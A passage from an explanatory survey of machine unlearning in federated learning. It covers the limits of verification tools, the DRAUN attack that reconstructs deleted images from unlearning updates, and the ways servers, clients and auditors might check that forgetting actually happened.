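In these tests, however, the "unlearned" classifier was a retrained model. The experiments therefore show that Skyeye can recognise a model that has forgotten the data, but not that it can detect a method that only appears to work. It may well miss the kind of failure that Dehghani and colleagues found, because the generator learns from the classifier's outputs. A classifier that no longer outputs "3" gives the generator little information about how to draw a 3, even if the classifier's features still group the 3s together.

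Skyeye also tests only whole classes, so a hospital could not use it to check whether the model had forgotten one patient. The user needs enough real images and computing power to train two networks, which could be difficult on a phone.

The paper also proposes its own unlearning method for federated learning, based on an incompetent teacher. The server runs the method and must first collect the examples that clients want forgotten. This supplies the missing data but gives up the main protection of federated learning, which is that clients do not share their raw data.

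### The unlearning step can reveal the deleted data

During ordinary training, a client's update combines the effects of many images, but an update sent to forget one image may depend mostly on that image. *DRAUN* describes an attack by a server that follows the protocol but analyzes the updates it receives. The server uses a client's unlearning update to reconstruct the images the client asked to delete, without knowing which unlearning method the client used.

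The table gives the average similarity between the original and reconstructed images, where 1 means identical. The client was forgetting a single image each time, and each average covers ten images.

| Images | Method of Halimi and colleagues | Two methods that also train on retained data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.64 and 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 0.65 and 0.73 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.93 | 0.76 and 0.76 |
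| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 1.00 | 0.99 and 0.99 |

Using retained examples makes the reconstruction harder because their effects are mixed into the same update. An earlier attack, designed for ordinary unlearning, failed against these two methods on CIFAR-10, with similarities of about zero.

The results in the table are close to the best case for the attacker, because the network was small and the server knew the images' labels and how many the client was deleting. When a client deleted two or four images together, the reconstructions of handwritten characters remained accurate, but those of CIFAR-100 photographs became noisier. A client that deletes thousands of records at once would therefore be harder to attack than one that deletes a single photograph.

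The server must also see the client's update separately, because Halimi and colleagues' method makes the departing client's model the new global model. Secure aggregation therefore cannot hide the update among those of other clients. Clients could instead add noise to the update or remove its smallest entries. In the tests, both made the reconstructions worse but also made the model less accurate.

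### Who could verify forgetting in a federation

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) distinguishes checks of a model's behaviour from checks of its weights. Checking the weights requires a reference model that never saw the forgotten data, and no single party in a federation can train one. The server and the remaining clients could train one together, but this would be the full retraining that unlearning tries to avoid, and they could then use the reference model in place of the unlearned one.

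| Party | What it can use | What it cannot determine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Departing client | Its own data and the models it receives | How a retrained model would respond to its data |
| Server | Every version of the global model | How any version responds to the client's data |
| Remaining clients | The retain set | Whether the model still recognises the departed client's examples |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the others provide | Whether that evidence is honest and complete |

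Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether the server carried out the promised procedure correctly, and the other is whether the procedure removed all of the data's influence. They compare four ways of checking:

- **Cryptographic proofs** can show that the server performed the right calculation without revealing anyone's data, but they are slow and large for big models.
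- **Secure hardware** can certify that the server loaded the right program. This is faster, but does not guarantee that the program ran to the end without interference, and the protected memory is too small for most large models.
- **A shared ledger**, such as a blockchain, can keep a record that nobody can secretly alter. It does not prove that the recorded steps were carried out correctly.
- **Testing the model**, for example with a membership attack, is cheap and looks at the result itself. But a dishonest server could fake the results or never run the unlearning procedure.

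The first three methods provide evidence that the procedure was carried out, which helps only if the procedure works. In the two-client example, a server could prove that it had subtracted all of B's updates, but after ten rounds the weight would still be −4 instead of 4.

Several systems guard against dishonest servers. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), clients use a cryptographic fingerprint to check that the server has not replaced the agreed result with a forged one. *EFU* (2025) encrypts client updates so that the server has to include an unlearning update and cannot distinguish it from an ordinary one. This should also make attacks like *DRAUN* harder. Neither system checks whether the update made the model forget.

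Ng and colleagues describe certificates that concern the result of unlearning. One method for recommendation systems subtracts a departing client's stored updates and estimates a limit on the remaining error. Such a limit could replace the reference model, but it depends on assumptions about how quickly the loss changes, and this method requires a history of client updates.

A departing client can prepare its own test. In VeriFi, a system that Romandini and colleagues describe, the client chooses "markers" from its own data before it leaves. These are examples that were hard for the model or whose loss varied most during training, so they are more likely than ordinary examples to show what the model learned from this client. The client trains its local model on them once more and later checks how the global model responds to them. In *PrivEraserVerify*, Goswami (2026) also proposes fingerprints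 that let participants confirm unlearning themselves.

Clients can also plant a backdoor as a marker, but Wang and colleagues point out that its disappearance shows only that the model has forgotten the backdoor, not that it has forgotten the other features of the marked examples. A server that recognised the markers could also remove only the markers.

Bringing in an auditor creates another privacy risk. *Verifiably Forgotten?* describes an attack in which clients submit proof of their unlearning to an auditor, who checks it honestly but also uses it to infer the deleted data.

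A departing client that still has its data can run a simpler check. A hospital could compare the model's responses to the patients it removed with its responses to similar patients whose records were never used in training. A retrained model would have been trained on neither group, so any consistent difference would suggest that the model still retains information about the removed patients, or has overcorrected. Kurmanji and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to decide when to stop SCRUB. The check requires enough patients in both groups to rule out chance, and it cannot detect knowledge that no longer shows in the model's answers. Someone who has deleted an app along with its data cannot run the check.
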